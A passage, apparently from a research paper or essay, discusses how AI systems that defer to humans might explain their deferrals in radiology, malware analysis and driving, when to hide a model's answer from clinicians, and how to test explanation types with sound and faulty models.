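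Giving the reason for a deferral probably also helps if the person can check it quickly. A radiologist who learns that the scanner was not in the training data has reason to distrust the model on the whole batch, while a blurred image may only require another scan. CADE similarly shows malware analysts which features set a file apart from known families. A driver has no time to read a reason and needs an alert that makes the required action obvious.

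Showing the model's answer may do harm. In the X-ray data that Sun and colleagues used, AI help improved the radiologists' accuracy on some conditions but not on others. A system could hide the answer where help has tended to mislead, or until the doctor has recorded an opinion.

Researchers could compare these options by showing groups of clinicians a mix of cases from a sound model and a faulty one, with a different kind of explanation for each group. They would need to count how often clinicians took over when the model was right as well as when it was wrong, since a clinician who took over every case would catch all the model's errors but save no work.
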